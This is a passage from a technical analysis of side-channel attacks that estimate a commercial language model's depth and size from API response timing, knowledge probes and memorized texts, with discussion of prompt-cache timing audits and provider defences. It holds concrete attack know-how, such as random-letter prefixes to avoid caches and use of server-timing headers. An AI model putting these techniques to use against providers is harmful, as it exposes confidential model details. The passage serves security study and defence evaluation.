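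| Model | Formula with default ratios | True total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 billion | 8.0 billion | 0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7.8 billion | 7.3 billion | +7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.1 billion | 8.2 billion | +11% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.8 billion | 7.6 billion | −24% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 1.1 billion | 6.9 billion | −84% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.2 billion | 30.5 billion | −89% |

The formula works reasonably well for dense models but fails for the two MoE models at the bottom. Its result for Qwen3-30B-A3B is close to the 3.4 billion active parameters and far below the total. To estimate the total, the attacker would have to know that each layer has 128 experts with a feed-forward width of 768. Including all of them in f gives 128 × 768 ÷ 2,048 = 48, and the formula then returns about 30 billion.

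The error would be even larger for a model such as Kimi K3. The default formula gives about 62 billion parameters for the layers when it uses the model's true depth of 93 layers and width of 7,168, but the model has 2.8 trillion parameters in total.

Ellis and colleagues write in a footnote that they looked up each model's true ratios in a registry where they could, but their pseudocode always uses the defaults. The published errors suggest that they used the true ratios. If the width and ratios are right, a depth error affects only the weights in the layers, which make up 85% of Qwen3 8B. A depth error of 35% should then cause a parameter error of 0.85 × 35% = 30%, which matches the published figure. With the default ratios, the parameter error would be 22% if the depth was too low or 45% if it was too high. The OLMo 3 7B figures also fit the true ratios and not the defaults.

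### Timing compared with a fixed guess

The guess of 32 layers, tried earlier on every model in the study, can also be checked on the validation models alone. Ellis and colleagues make no such comparison, but their list gives the depths of the 19 validation models with at least 3 billion parameters:

| True depth | Number of models | Error of guessing 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 100% |
| 28 | 2 | 14% |
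| 32 | 6 | 0% |
| 36 | 3 | 11% |
| 40 | 5 | 20% |
| 48 | 2 | 33% |

The guess has an average error of 17%, about a third of the 53% from timing. Without OLMoE, the 16-layer model, the average would be 13%. The guess is also more accurate for all three models with good timing results. It is off by 14% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 0% for OLMo 3 7B and 11% for Qwen3 8B, compared with 16%, 20% and 35% from timing.

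The fixed guess of 32 layers relies on knowing the models' depths in hindsight. But the researchers could have made the same guess before looking at the validation set, because 32 is also the median depth of the seven development models. The exact number makes little difference, because any fixed guess from 16 to 50 layers would have had an average error below 53%.

Parameter counts give a similar result. Guessing 4 billion for all 19 models, again with hindsight, would be off by 41% on average.

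The errors don't show that timing beats a reasonable guess, though response times may still contain information about depth. The models tested are so alike that a fixed guess can't be far wrong. The 19 models have only 14 different sets of dimensions, because several are new releases of an old design. Only Qwen3-30B-A3B, which appears twice, has more than 8.2 billion parameters. A better test would include models with 30, 60 and 120 layers and check whether timing at least puts them in the right order.

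### What a real attacker would have to do without

The experiment also made estimation easier by using true architectural ratios, which are available only for models with public configurations. Using the default instead for Qwen 2.5 7B would add a 24% error even if the timing were exact.

Ellis and colleagues also used the configuration to set the prompt lengths, which they scaled to each target's crossover. An outsider would have to guess the right range.

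The estimates also assume knowledge of the exact vocabulary size, though its estimated effect on the parameter count is below 2%. Knowing the model's family matters much more, because the Qwen 3.5 models needed their own slope. The 53% figure therefore applies to an attacker who already knows the width, vocabulary size and family of a model whose details are supposed to be secret.

### Estimating size from obscure facts

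Two methods estimate a model's size, but not its depth, from what it has memorized instead of from response times. They need only text from the API and don't depend on the provider's hardware.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asks models for facts they can't work out, such as the year a small museum opened. A model has to have stored the answer, and earlier research suggests that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A model that answers more of these questions correctly should therefore have more parameters.

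The test has 1,400 questions, 200 at each of seven levels of difficulty. The easiest ask for facts such as the capital of Norway, and one of the hardest asks which country Tadekho Hill is in. Many of the difficult questions are about little-known computer scientists and require the answer to name a specific paper, system, institution or colleague, so that a model can't get full marks by guessing a popular research field. Li assigned the levels using six models of increasing size, from Qwen 2.5 0.5B to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to a level if that level's model answers it correctly and the next smaller one doesn't. Another language model marks the answers.

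Li then fitted a line relating accuracy to the logarithm of the parameter count for 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rises by about 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. To test the line, he left out each model in turn and estimated its size from a line fitted to the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, meaning 48% too high or 32% too low. The estimates were within a factor of 2 of the actual size for 72% of the models and within a factor of 3 for 86%.

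A median can't be compared directly with NightVision's mean of 53%. But Li's test is much harder to pass by guessing, because the largest model is more than 10,000 times the size of the smallest, so no single guess could be within a factor of 100 of both. Li's method also works better for total parameters than for active ones, which timing can't do. Among the MoE models, total size explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, and active size explained 41%.

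The weakness of estimating a model's size from its accuracy on questions is that a change of 5 percentage points in accuracy doubles or halves the estimate. Refusals can easily cause a change that large, because a model that declines to answer scores the same as one that doesn't know. At the fifth level of difficulty, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%.

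Some of the estimates follow implausible trends. With thinking mode off, the estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 are 892 billion, 1.3 trillion, 538 billion and 236 billion parameters. Li attributes the fall to more frequent refusals rather than smaller models, and treats such estimates as lower bounds. His set of 93 open models excludes any that refused excessively or that later training had degraded. The published accuracy therefore doesn't cover excessive refusals, which seem to be the problem that affects commercial models most.

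Sturb and LawrenceC independently checked Li's test and found that the scoring he had described differed from the scoring he had used, and that the largest estimates depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. Li then rescored the whole test without the penalty. Changing the penalty barely affects the fit to open models but can change the estimate for a commercial model by a factor of 2 or 3, so a good fit to open models doesn't guarantee accurate estimates for closed ones.

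### Estimating size from famous books

Nikolić uses texts that nearly every model was trained on. He gives a model a fragment from one of 37 popular texts, including *Alice in Wonderland*, *Hamlet* and the Bible, and asks for the next word. Larger models get more of these words right. Fragments come in six lengths, from 4 to 24 words, and he samples 100 of each length from every text. Since the wording of the request can affect the answer, he asks in five ways and counts a fragment as correct if any answer is right. He also tests four obscure texts for comparison, which brings the total to 123,000 prompts and a few million input tokens per model.

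Each model's results are a list of 444 accuracy figures. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, reduces each list to the single number that best separates the models. Nikolić fits a curve relating that number to model size, using 19 dense open models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. When he leaves out each model in turn and estimates its size from the others, every estimate is within a factor of 2 of the actual size.

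He doesn't trust the curve for MoE models, so he gives only a lower bound for them. The bound is the higher of half the curve's estimate and the size of the largest dense model that the target clearly beats. For 16 open MoE models, the bounds were between 11% and 86% of the sizes he lists. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, for example, has a trillion parameters, but its bound is 111 billion.

One of Nikolić's 16 bounds probably exceeded the model's true size, although he reports that none did. For WizardLM-2 8x22B, he lists a bound of 151 billion parameters and a true size of 176 billion, which is 8 × 22 billion. But the experts share their attention weights, so the total is smaller, and Mistral gives 141 billion for the base model. The curve's estimate of 302 billion is far above even Nikolić's figure, which contradicts his argument that an MoE model can't look bigger than its total size. The bound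 is still a useful rule of thumb, but it isn't guaranteed to hold.

### What the two methods give for commercial models

For models in both studies, the estimates are far apart:

| Model | Li's estimate (90% range) | Nikolić's curve | Nikolić's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion (0.7–6.9) | 122 billion | 111 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion (0.3–3.4) | 163 billion | 111 billion |
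| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion (0.5–5.1) | 866 billion | 433 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.8 trillion (0.2–2.5) | 563 billion | 405 billion |

The Claude estimates in the second column are for thinking mode, while Nikolić turned reasoning off. His figures are lower bounds, so a bound of 111 billion parameters is consistent with Li's estimate of 2.2 trillion. But the two methods rank the models differently. Li estimates that GPT-4.1 is larger than Claude Opus 4.6, whereas Nikolić's curve puts Opus at seven times the size of GPT-4.1. The estimated size of Claude Haiku also falls between versions 3.5 and 4.5 on the factual questions but rises on the famous texts.

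The highest estimates are the least certain. Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, but the largest open model used to fit his line has 1.6 trillion. Nikolić's comparison with dense models can't give a bound above 405 billion parameters, because he had no larger dense model to compare with.

Erdil estimated from speed and price that GPT-4o has around 200 billion parameters, give or take a factor of 2. Nikolić's lower bound is 111 billion, and the model's score of 65.4% on Li's test corresponds to about 390 billion, with a range of 120 billion to 1.2 trillion. All three are compatible, but the ranges are so wide that their agreement only weakly supports any of them.

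GPT-3.5 Turbo allows a stricter test because researchers have measured its width, around 4,600, from its output scores. With Llama's proportions, each layer would have about 276 million parameters. Nikolić's curve gives 17 billion parameters, or about 60 layers, which is plausible. On Li's line, the model's score of 62.2% corresponds to about 250 billion parameters, or nearly 900 layers. Even the bottom of the 90% range would require about 280 layers. Unless GPT-3.5 Turbo is a mixture of experts, the estimate from the factual test seems much too large.

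## Whether the signal survives in a commercial service

As of December 2026, no published test appears to have recovered the depth of a commercial model from its time to first token. Ellis and colleagues timed only models they ran themselves, and Epoch AI timed commercial models but didn't try to count their layers. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from how serving systems work and from timing attacks that have extracted other secrets from commercial services.

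A service adds several delays to prefill. A delay that is the same for every request drops out when the attacker compares prompts of different lengths, and random variation averages out over many requests. A delay that changes with prompt length alters the slope itself, and sending more requests only measures the wrong slope more precisely. Most delays have more than one of these effects:

| Source of delay | Same for every request | Varies at random | Changes with prompt length |
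|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Basic round trip | Jitter | Uploading the prompt |
| Queueing | – | Waiting for a free processor | Extra waiting if the scheduler puts long prompts last |
| Batching with other users | – | How busy the chip is | Slower arithmetic throughout prefill |
| Splitting prompts into chunks | – | – | Overhead for each chunk |
| Prompt caching | A stored system prompt | Whether the request reaches a machine with a copy | Skipping part of the customer's own prompt |
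| Routing | – | Faster and slower machines | Separate machines for long prompts |
| Safety filters | Fixed checks | – | Reading the whole prompt |
| Hidden reasoning | – | Number of hidden tokens | Slower decoding after long prompts |

### How the delays distort the slope

Random noise is probably the easiest problem to solve. On the illustrative chip used earlier, Llama 3.1 8B would take about 1 second to prefill 20,000 tokens and 2 seconds to prefill 32,000. If the other delays had a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds, averaging 100 requests at each length would measure the 1-second difference to within about 3%.

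Comparing response times for short and long prompts works only if conditions are the same for both. An attacker who sent the short prompts at night and the long ones during working hours would mistake delay from a busier queue for evidence of a deeper model. Sending the prompts in random order solves this.

Upload time has a larger effect on the measurement when the hardware is faster. At about four bytes per token, 12,000 extra tokens take 19 milliseconds to send over a 20-megabit connection, which is 2% of the 1-second difference. If the provider split the work perfectly across eight chips, the difference would shrink to about 0.12 seconds and the upload would make the slope 15% too steep.

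How long a request waits in a queue depends on what other customers send. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) describes how a cache hit that lets one request skip prefill also lets the requests queued behind it start sooner. An attacker can reduce the effect of queueing by using only the fastest responses at each length, since a queue can only add time. But the fastest responses may also come from requests that hit a cache or reached a better machine.

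Batching, in which a server processes several customers' requests together to keep its chips busy, is harder to correct for. If other customers use half of a chip's arithmetic capacity on average, prefill takes twice as long at every prompt length, and a 32-layer model appears to have 64 layers. Timing an open model on the same service would correct for this only if the machines running it were equally busy.

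Many servers also split a long prompt into chunks, so that other customers' answers don't stall while the server processes it. Each chunk takes one pass through the model, and that pass may include work for other customers. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, lengthening the prompt from 20,000 to 32,000 tokens adds about six passes. If the other work adds 20 milliseconds to each pass, the slope is about 12% too steep, and this error changes with the load.

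For each chunk, the GPU also has to read back the keys and values of the earlier ones. This extra reading grows with the square of the prompt's length, so a fit can't separate it from attention, but it adds little time. For a 32,768-token prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, it comes to about 32 gigabytes, which an H200 can read in 7 milliseconds.

A safety filter can add a second model's running time to the measurement. Suppose a provider screens every prompt with a model the size of Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers and a width of 2,048, before passing it to Llama 3.1 8B. The filter's depth times its width is a quarter of the larger model's, so if both ran on equally fast chips, the attacker would measure 40 layers instead of 32. A provider that ran the filter at the same time as the main model would avoid most of this delay.

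Routing prompts by length can put a kink in the timing curve. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI charges double the normal input price when a prompt to a GPT-5.6 model exceeds 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic's price per token stays the same at every length. The price change doesn't prove that the hardware changes too, but if OpenAI sent the longer prompts to different machines, a single curve fitted across the threshold would combine two speeds.

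Some models generate hidden reasoning tokens before the first token that the customer can see, and these can account for most of the delay. At 20 milliseconds each, 200 hidden tokens take 4 seconds, about as long as prefill in the 30,000-token example near the start. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no setting that turns reasoning off. An attacker might still be able to time prefill by limiting the output to one token, if the service counts hidden tokens towards the limit. The request would then end just after prefill, without any visible text.

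### Repeated prompts and the cache

Prompt caching would interfere with NightVision's timing procedure on most large services. The service would store the prompt from the first of the 103 identical requests at each length and could reuse it for the other 102. Changing the length wouldn't prevent this, because every prompt repeats the same passage from the beginning, so a longer prompt starts with the text of a shorter one.

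Ellis and colleagues probably had no working cache on their server. Their measured times rose with prompt length roughly as the scaling law predicts, whereas fully cached prompts would have taken almost the same time at any length.

Partial reuse also distorts the estimates. If the service reuses a fraction f of each prompt, prefill still does 1 − f of the weight-matrix work and 1 − f² of the attention work, assuming the kernel skips masked positions. With 95% of each prompt in the cache, less than 10% of the attention work remains (1 − 0.95² = 0.0975), so a 32-layer model would appear to have about 3 layers.

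The solution is to begin each prompt differently. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) built prompts from random upper- and lower-case letters separated by spaces. Each letter is one token, so the attacker can also set the prompt's exact length. The chance that two such prompts share their first 15 tokens is below 1 in 10²⁵.

An attacker can also check for reuse without timing anything, because providers report the number of cached input tokens with a response. *KeyPooling* (2026), a study of services that relay requests to model providers, relies on this number. Anyone measuring a slope could use it to discard responses that reused cached computation.

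Commercial APIs now limit each cache to one organization, workspace or account, according to *Where the Savings Go*. This protects other customers' prompts, but an attacker who repeats a prompt can still hit their own cache. *CacheProbe* (2026) found clear timing differences from caching within a single account at Groq and Fireworks, two companies that host open models. It also found caches shared between accounts when requests went through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. A standard test passage sent through such a gateway might therefore already be cached because another customer had used it.

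### The Stanford audit

In September and early October 2024, Gu and colleagues at Stanford tested 17 providers to find out which ones cached prompts and which shared those caches between customers. They ran the tests from California.

For each test, they collected 250 response times from prompts that should hit the cache and 250 from prompts that should miss it. Each prompt had 5,000 tokens, and each answer was limited to one token. To produce a possible hit, they first sent a random prompt up to 25 times, then timed either the same prompt or one that shared its first 95%. To produce a miss, they timed a new random prompt. They mixed the two kinds of request in random order so that changes in load would affect both.

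They compared the two sets of times with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and makes no assumption about the shape of the noise. They required a p-value below 10⁻⁸, and a lower one when they ran several tests on the same service. The most expensive tests used about 34 million prompt tokens and cost between $1.69 and $8.44 each.

Gu and colleagues found caching at 8 of the 17 providers they audited. Seven of the eight, including OpenAI, shared a cache between unrelated customers on at least one model. After the researchers reported this, at least five providers made changes, such as ending the sharing between organizations or updating their documentation.

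The audit also revealed part of the architecture of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a commercial model that turns a text into a vector that software can use for search. OpenAI had not said whether the model was a decoder, in which each token attends only to earlier tokens, or an encoder, in which every token attends to the whole text. Gu and colleagues found that the model responded faster to a prompt that shared its beginning, but not its ending, with an earlier one. The output changed with the ending, so the service was not simply returning an old answer. In an encoder, a new ending changes the vectors of all the earlier tokens too, so the service could not have reused stored work from the shared beginning. The researchers therefore concluded that the model is a decoder, assuming it is a transformer.

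This does infer something about a hidden architecture from the response times of a live service. But it only distinguishes between two designs, and it relies on whether a prompt can hit the cache rather than how long each layer takes.

The same model shows why averaging repeated requests can be misleading. In one series, Gu and colleagues sent an identical prompt 25 times and recorded the time that OpenAI's server reported:

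| Output vector | Number of responses | Server time |
|---|---|---|
| The usual one | 15 | 76–124 ms |
| A slightly different one, with fast responses | 6 | 32–39 ms |
| Several others | 4 | 100–280 ms |

They interpret the fast responses as cache hits and suggest that the service may store keys and values at lower precision, which would explain the small change in the vector. The last group may come from different GPU models. If so, the 25 response times mix cached and uncached work on different chips, and their average wouldn't describe any particular machine. The numerical differences could help an attacker sort the responses before averaging them, but a chat API that returns only text reveals much less.

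### Identifying conversations from packet times

*Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) showed that small differences in timing also survive transmission over the internet. The attacker monitors encrypted traffic between another person and a language model, and can see when packets arrive but can't read them.

The attack relies on methods that make some text quicker to generate. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. The large model keeps the proposals before the first error and continues from there. It accepts most proposals when the text is predictable, so predictable text is generated faster.

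Carlini and Nasr first tested whether an eavesdropper could tell if someone had asked GPT-3.5 for the first 50 numbers in order or for 50 random numbers. They sent each request 250 times to learn its timing pattern, then identified new requests with 94.7% accuracy. On the ChatGPT website, they could tell medical questions from programming questions about 80% of the time. They identified the user's language, out of ten, about half the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

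The first attempt on Claude 3 Opus did much worse, succeeding 60% of the time. The error was systematic, so more data would not have removed it. Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet, so the gaps between packets didn't always match the gaps between tokens. Each token added about 150 bytes to the packet, so Carlini and Nasr could count the tokens from the packet's size. With that correction, they distinguished the two requests with 100% accuracy.

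The timing patterns also went out of date for some models. Over a month, the attack on GPT-3.5 worked at first and then suddenly became no better than guessing, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. The attack on GPT-4 Turbo gradually became less accurate, while the attacks on two Claude models stayed accurate. The same kind of change could distort a depth estimate, so an attacker should time the target and the reference models on the same days.

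Carlini and Nasr's results concern decoding rather than prefill, so they are more of a problem for size estimates based on output speed. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo wrote its first 100 tokens twice as fast for easy requests as for hard ones. Erdil estimated the size of later models from their output speeds, and a speed measured on unusually predictable text could make a model look much smaller than it is.

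### Why a yes-or-no difference is easier to measure

The audit only had to establish whether cached prompts were faster, so a difference of 10 milliseconds would have proved caching as well as one of 100, as long as it was clearly not zero. An attacker estimating depth has to measure the size of the difference accurately, because a slope that is 50% too steep gives an estimate with 50% too many layers.

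Most systematic errors also affected the audit's cache hits and misses equally. Both used prompts of the same length, so uploading and filtering took about the same time. Busy chips could change the size of the gap between hits and misses but were unlikely to create one where no caching existed. To measure a slope, the attacker has to compare prompts of different lengths, so errors that grow with length don't cancel out.

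The audit didn't have to infer a property of the model from response times either. Carlini and Nasr avoided the same problem by training their classifier on the service they were attacking, so they didn't need to know why different requests produced different patterns. An attacker can't train a classifier this way to find a closed model's depth, because nobody outside the company can label the timings with the correct depth.

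Most of the prefill time saved by a cache hit also came from computation with the weight matrices, which the fitted scaling law leaves out. At 5,000 tokens, attention accounts for only about 16% of the operations in Llama 3.1 8B, the model that the audit timed at several providers. Longer prompts would increase attention's share, but they would also increase the errors from chunks, filters and uploads.

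Even the easier measurement, telling cache hits from misses, sometimes failed. DeepSeek's API reported reusing cached tokens, but Gu and colleagues found no significant difference in time to first token between hits and misses, even though a hit skipped nearly all the prefill for a 5,000-token prompt. DeepSeek keeps its cache on disk, so loading the stored work may have taken about as long as recomputing it. Alternatively, other delays may have hidden the time saved.

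Gu and colleagues also tested Fireworks' Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They found no clear relationship between a model's size and how well they could tell cache hits from misses. Hits should be easier to spot in a deeper and wider model, because each one saves more computation. But the host may have used more chips for the larger models, which would have shortened the time saved, or those models' response times may have been noisier. The measure combines the size of the timing gap with the amount of noise, so it can't separate these explanations. Still, the result hints that the extra computation in a large model doesn't directly give a customer a clearer signal.

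### Times reported by the server

Some APIs include the server's own timing in the response, often in undocumented HTTP headers. In autumn 2024, Gu and colleagues found such times at 11 of the 17 providers they examined: Amazon, Cohere, Fireworks, Google, Groq, Lepton, Mistral, OctoAI, OpenAI, Replicate and Together. They found none at Anthropic or DeepSeek. The list may have changed since, because a provider can drop an undocumented field without warning.

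These times remove the network, the upload and the attacker's own software from the measurement. This can make a large difference. Gu, Li and colleagues, in *Timing Attacks on Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, an earlier version of the audit, plotted the client's and the server's times for the same services:

| Service | Client's time | Server's time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B on Fireworks | 0.3–0.7 seconds | 0.03–0.10 seconds |
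| GPT-4o mini on OpenAI | 0.2–0.9 seconds | 0.10–0.50 seconds |

At Fireworks, most of the customer's wait fell outside the time the server measured. At OpenAI, the time measured by the server still varied by a factor of about five for prompts of the same length. Network delay can't explain that variation, but cache hits account for part of it.

Server times also gave stronger evidence of caching. In a test on GPT-4o mini within one account, the p-value was about 10⁻²⁶ with the client's clock and 10⁻³⁹ with the server's.

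The usefulness of a server-reported time for estimating depth depends on what it includes. A total that includes queueing and safety filters still contains some of the worst errors in the slope. A field that reported only prefill time would exclude queueing and might exclude the filters, but the attacker would still have to deal with batching, routing and unknown hardware. If the header is undocumented, the attacker can't tell from the header alone which of these times it reports.

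### Errors in the attacker's own software

The attacker's program can also distort the measurement. *Your LLM's time to first token might be measuring your HTTP client* describes a benchmark that read incoming data in blocks of 8 kilobytes. The read function waited until the block was full or the response ended, so the program recorded the first token long after it arrived.

The blog post reports a test of this mistake on a single computer, without a language model. A local server sent a short piece of text after 20 milliseconds and kept the connection open for another 180. In 20 trials each, a program that read the data as it arrived received the text after a median of 25 milliseconds, while the buffered version received it after 210. The 185-millisecond error was very consistent, so repeating the test would not have revealed it.

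This error would barely affect a measurement with one-token answers, because the response ends almost as soon as the token arrives. With longer answers, the buffered program would count some or all of the decoding time as time to first token. Decoding usually slows as the prompt gets longer, so the error would affect the slope as well as the total.

The opposite mistake is to stop timing too early. Before the first visible text, a streaming API may send a keep-alive message, an empty piece of text, or a speaker label. If the server sends one of these before prefill finishes, a program that counts it as the first token will record nearly the same time for every prompt. The slope and the estimated number of layers would then both be close to zero.

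### A test that would settle the question

Researchers could test the attack on commercial services without any company's secrets, because several hosts sell access to the same open models, whose depths are public. An organizer could time these models through the hosts and give the timings to an analyst who doesn't know which model produced them. The analyst would estimate the depths, and the organizer would compare the estimates with the true values.

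The first round should use dense models with full attention, which suit the scaling law best. Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B have 16, 32 and 126 layers, so a single guess couldn't be close for all three. If the method fails on these models, it is unlikely to work on designs that limit attention.

The organizer should collect the data and give the analyst only the prompt lengths, response times and cached-token counts. An analyst with direct access might recognize a model from its answers and look up its depth, and a relay that hid the model's name would add its own delay. The organizer should start each prompt with random letters and send the different lengths in random order over several days.

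The width is a harder problem because the analyst needs it to calculate the depth, but anyone who knows that a Llama model has a width of 4,096 can guess that it has 32 layers. The analyst should therefore fix the whole calculation in advance, including the correction for hardware speed, and let a program apply it. The organizer should also compare the results with estimates based on width alone, since timing would have to be more accurate than those estimates to show that it adds information.

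Timing each model on several hosts would show how much the service affects the depth estimate. A model has the same depth on every host, so any consistent difference between the estimates must come from the hardware, the serving software or the load. If the estimates for a single model differed by a factor of two between hosts, an attacker couldn't trust an estimate for a closed model on one unknown host. If they agreed to within about 20% and were close to the true depth, that would be the first real evidence that the attack works outside the laboratory.

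NightVision's full timing procedure is cheap to run on small models. It takes about 48 million tokens for a model such as Llama 3.1 8B, which would cost between $2.40 and $12 for each model on each host at the prices in the Stanford audit. The largest models would cost more, but even at $5 per million tokens, that many tokens would cost only $240.

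## Whether providers can hide the timing, and what it costs them

Ellis and colleagues write that response timing "cannot easily be hidden", but they did not test any defences. A provider can easily add a delay by having its gateway, the server that passes answers on to customers, hold each response before sending it. But NightVision infers depth from how fast the response time grows with prompt length, and it is harder to choose a delay that changes that slope.

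Nobody appears to have tested whether added delays can defeat an attacker who fits a slope to response time against prompt length, so the values in the table below are calculated rather than measured. They use Llama 3.1 8B on the illustrative chip from earlier, where prefill takes about 1 second for 20,000 tokens and 2 seconds for 32,000. An attacker who knows the model's width and the chip's speed infers 32 layers from that 1-second difference. Anything that increases or decreases the difference changes the estimate in proportion.

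| What the provider does | Extra wait at 20,000 tokens | Extra wait at 32,000 tokens | Layers inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Adds 0.5 seconds to every response | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 32 |
| Adds a random delay that averages 0.5 seconds | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | About 32 |
| Sends responses only at half-second steps | About 0.25 s | About 0.25 s | About 32 |
| Makes every prefill take 50% longer | 0.5 s | 1 s | 48 |
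| Pads responses to the curve of a 64-layer model | 1 s | 2 s | 64 |
| Holds every response for at least 2 seconds | 1 s | 0 | 0 |

### Delays that leave the slope alone

A constant delay only moves the whole curve up, and NightVision's baseline subtraction removes it even before the fit.

A random delay averages out over many requests if it doesn't depend on prompt length. With a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds, the mean of 100 requests has a standard error of 200 ÷ √100 = 20 milliseconds. To make the 1-second difference uncertain by 50%, the provider would need a standard deviation of about 3.5 seconds. Because delays can't be negative, this would also add seconds to the average wait, for example 3.5 seconds if the delays were exponentially distributed. The attacker could then keep only the fastest response at each length, since the shortest of 100 exponential delays would be about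 35 milliseconds.

The provider could instead calculate the delay from the text of the prompt, so that repeating a prompt always gave the same delay. That would stop an attacker who sends one prompt 100 times, but not one who already starts every prompt with different random letters to avoid the cache.

Coarse time steps look more promising. After the first timing attacks through web pages, browser makers reduced the precision of the clock that a page could read. But as Vasilikos, Nielson and colleagues explain in *Timing Leaks and Coarse-Grained Clocks*, this works only when the attacker's program runs on the defender's platform, because the defender can't control a remote attacker's clock. A model provider would instead have to hold its responses until the next time step.

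Vasilikos and colleagues also proved that a coarser clock can leak more than a finer one. Suppose a system takes 2 seconds with one secret and 3 seconds with another. A clock that ticks every 2 seconds shows 2 in both cases, while a clock that ticks every 3 seconds shows 0 and 3. For a system without randomness, they showed that a coarser clock is at least as safe if it ticks at a multiple of the finer clock's interval.

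With natural noise, even a well-chosen step hides little from an attacker who can repeat the measurement. Suppose a service sends responses only 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds after a request arrives, and so on, and its natural variation has a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds:

| True average time | Sent at 1 second | Sent at 1.5 seconds | Average time observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 seconds | 31% | 67% | 1.36 seconds |
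| 1.2 seconds | 16% | 77% | 1.45 seconds |

The observed averages differ by almost exactly the true difference of 0.1 seconds. Much larger steps would hide more, but customers would wait longer for every answer. If the steps followed the server's own clock instead of starting with each request, the attacker could recover the average time by sending requests at random moments, even without natural noise in the response times.

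### Delays that change the slope

Holding every response for a minimum time removes the slope only for prompts that finish within that time. An attacker can get past a 2-second minimum by sending more than about 32,000 tokens, and Llama 3.1 8B accepts up to 131,072. Prefill for a prompt of that maximum length would take about 22 seconds on the illustrative chip. To remove the slope for all prompt lengths, the provider would have to make every customer wait that long, even for a one-line question.

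Padding every model to one common curve is less wasteful because short prompts still get quick answers. But the curve has to be at least as high as the slowest model's. By the operation count, Llama 3.2 1B would need about 0.4 seconds for a 32,768-token prompt that Llama 3.1 8B processes in 2 seconds. Padding the smaller model to match would add about 1.6 seconds, and customers who bought it for its speed would lose most of their reason to use it. The common curve would also still give the attacker an upper limit on each model's unpadded response time, since no model behind it could be slower than the curve.

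A cheaper option is to multiply each model's prefill time by a secret factor, say between 1 and 2. The attacker couldn't tell this from a slower chip, so an absolute estimate of depth could be up to twice the true value. The factor has some weaknesses:

- It can't be less than 1, so the estimate becomes an upper limit on the depth instead of becoming useless.
- It cancels out if the attacker calibrates on an open model that the service slows by the same factor.
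- It has to stay fixed, because the attacker could average out a factor that changed with every request.
- It leaves the crossover length unchanged, so a rough width estimate based on the crossover would survive.

A provider can slow its responses without a timer by running prefill on fewer chips. Halving the number of chips ideally doubles the prefill time without using more chip time per prompt, so customers wait longer but the provider pays no more. A company that chooses a different number of chips for each model already scales its prefill times by a secret factor, even if it isn't trying to hide anything.

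A provider can also flatten the slope without slowing anyone down by using more chips for longer prompts. If it used twice as many chips for 32,000-token prompts as for 20,000-token prompts, and the work split perfectly, both would take about 1 second, and the attacker would see no growth. In practice, chips lose some time exchanging results, and the provider would have to keep enough of them free for long prompts. Still, this is the only defence considered here that customers might welcome.

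### Dummy work and false timings

Duddu and colleagues proposed two defences in 2018 but tested neither. One is to add dummy computations and layers so that running time no longer depends on the real depth. They note that the added delay could be a problem for applications that need an answer within a fixed time.

Dummy layers are a poor way to disguise a language model's timing because they keep expensive chips busy. Adding 16 dummy layers of the usual size would make a 32-layer model look like a 48-layer one, but prefill would take 50% longer and the chips would do 50% more work. A timer could add the same delay without the extra work, because a gateway can hold a finished response while the chips serve someone else.

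The second proposal is to corrupt the attacker's reference data with false combinations of time and depth, so that the regression fits the wrong relation. This could affect an attacker who calibrates on the provider's service, but can't work against one who times open models on their own machines. If the provider secretly doubled the response times of its open models, the attacker would overestimate β and report half the true depth for the closed model. However, customers of the open models would get slower service and could easily find a faster host.

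### What a limit on leakage would have to achieve

Computer scientists developed a general defence against timing leaks before commercial language models existed. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a mitigator that sits between a system and the outside world and delays the system's outputs. It shows that such mitigators can keep the leaked information below any chosen bound, though this reduces performance. In *Predictive mitigation of timing channels in interactive systems*, Zhang, Askarov and Myers (2011) extended the idea to services that answer requests from many clients. Their mitigator predicts response times from past behaviour and enforces the predictions by holding any output that is ready early until its predicted time.

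The guarantee limits leakage in bits, and a model's depth takes very few bits to specify, so a limit that protects a long password for years could let an attacker learn the depth in an afternoon. Picking one depth out of 128 takes only 7 bits (2⁷ = 128), and 2 bits are enough to tell whether a model has 8 to 16 layers, 16 to 32, 32 to 64 or 64 to 128. A service that released each response at one of three fixed times could leak up to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, per response, so five responses could in principle be enough to reveal the exact depth. To keep the total leak from 2,400 timing requests below 2 bits, the provider would have to hold the average to less than a thousandth of a bit per request.

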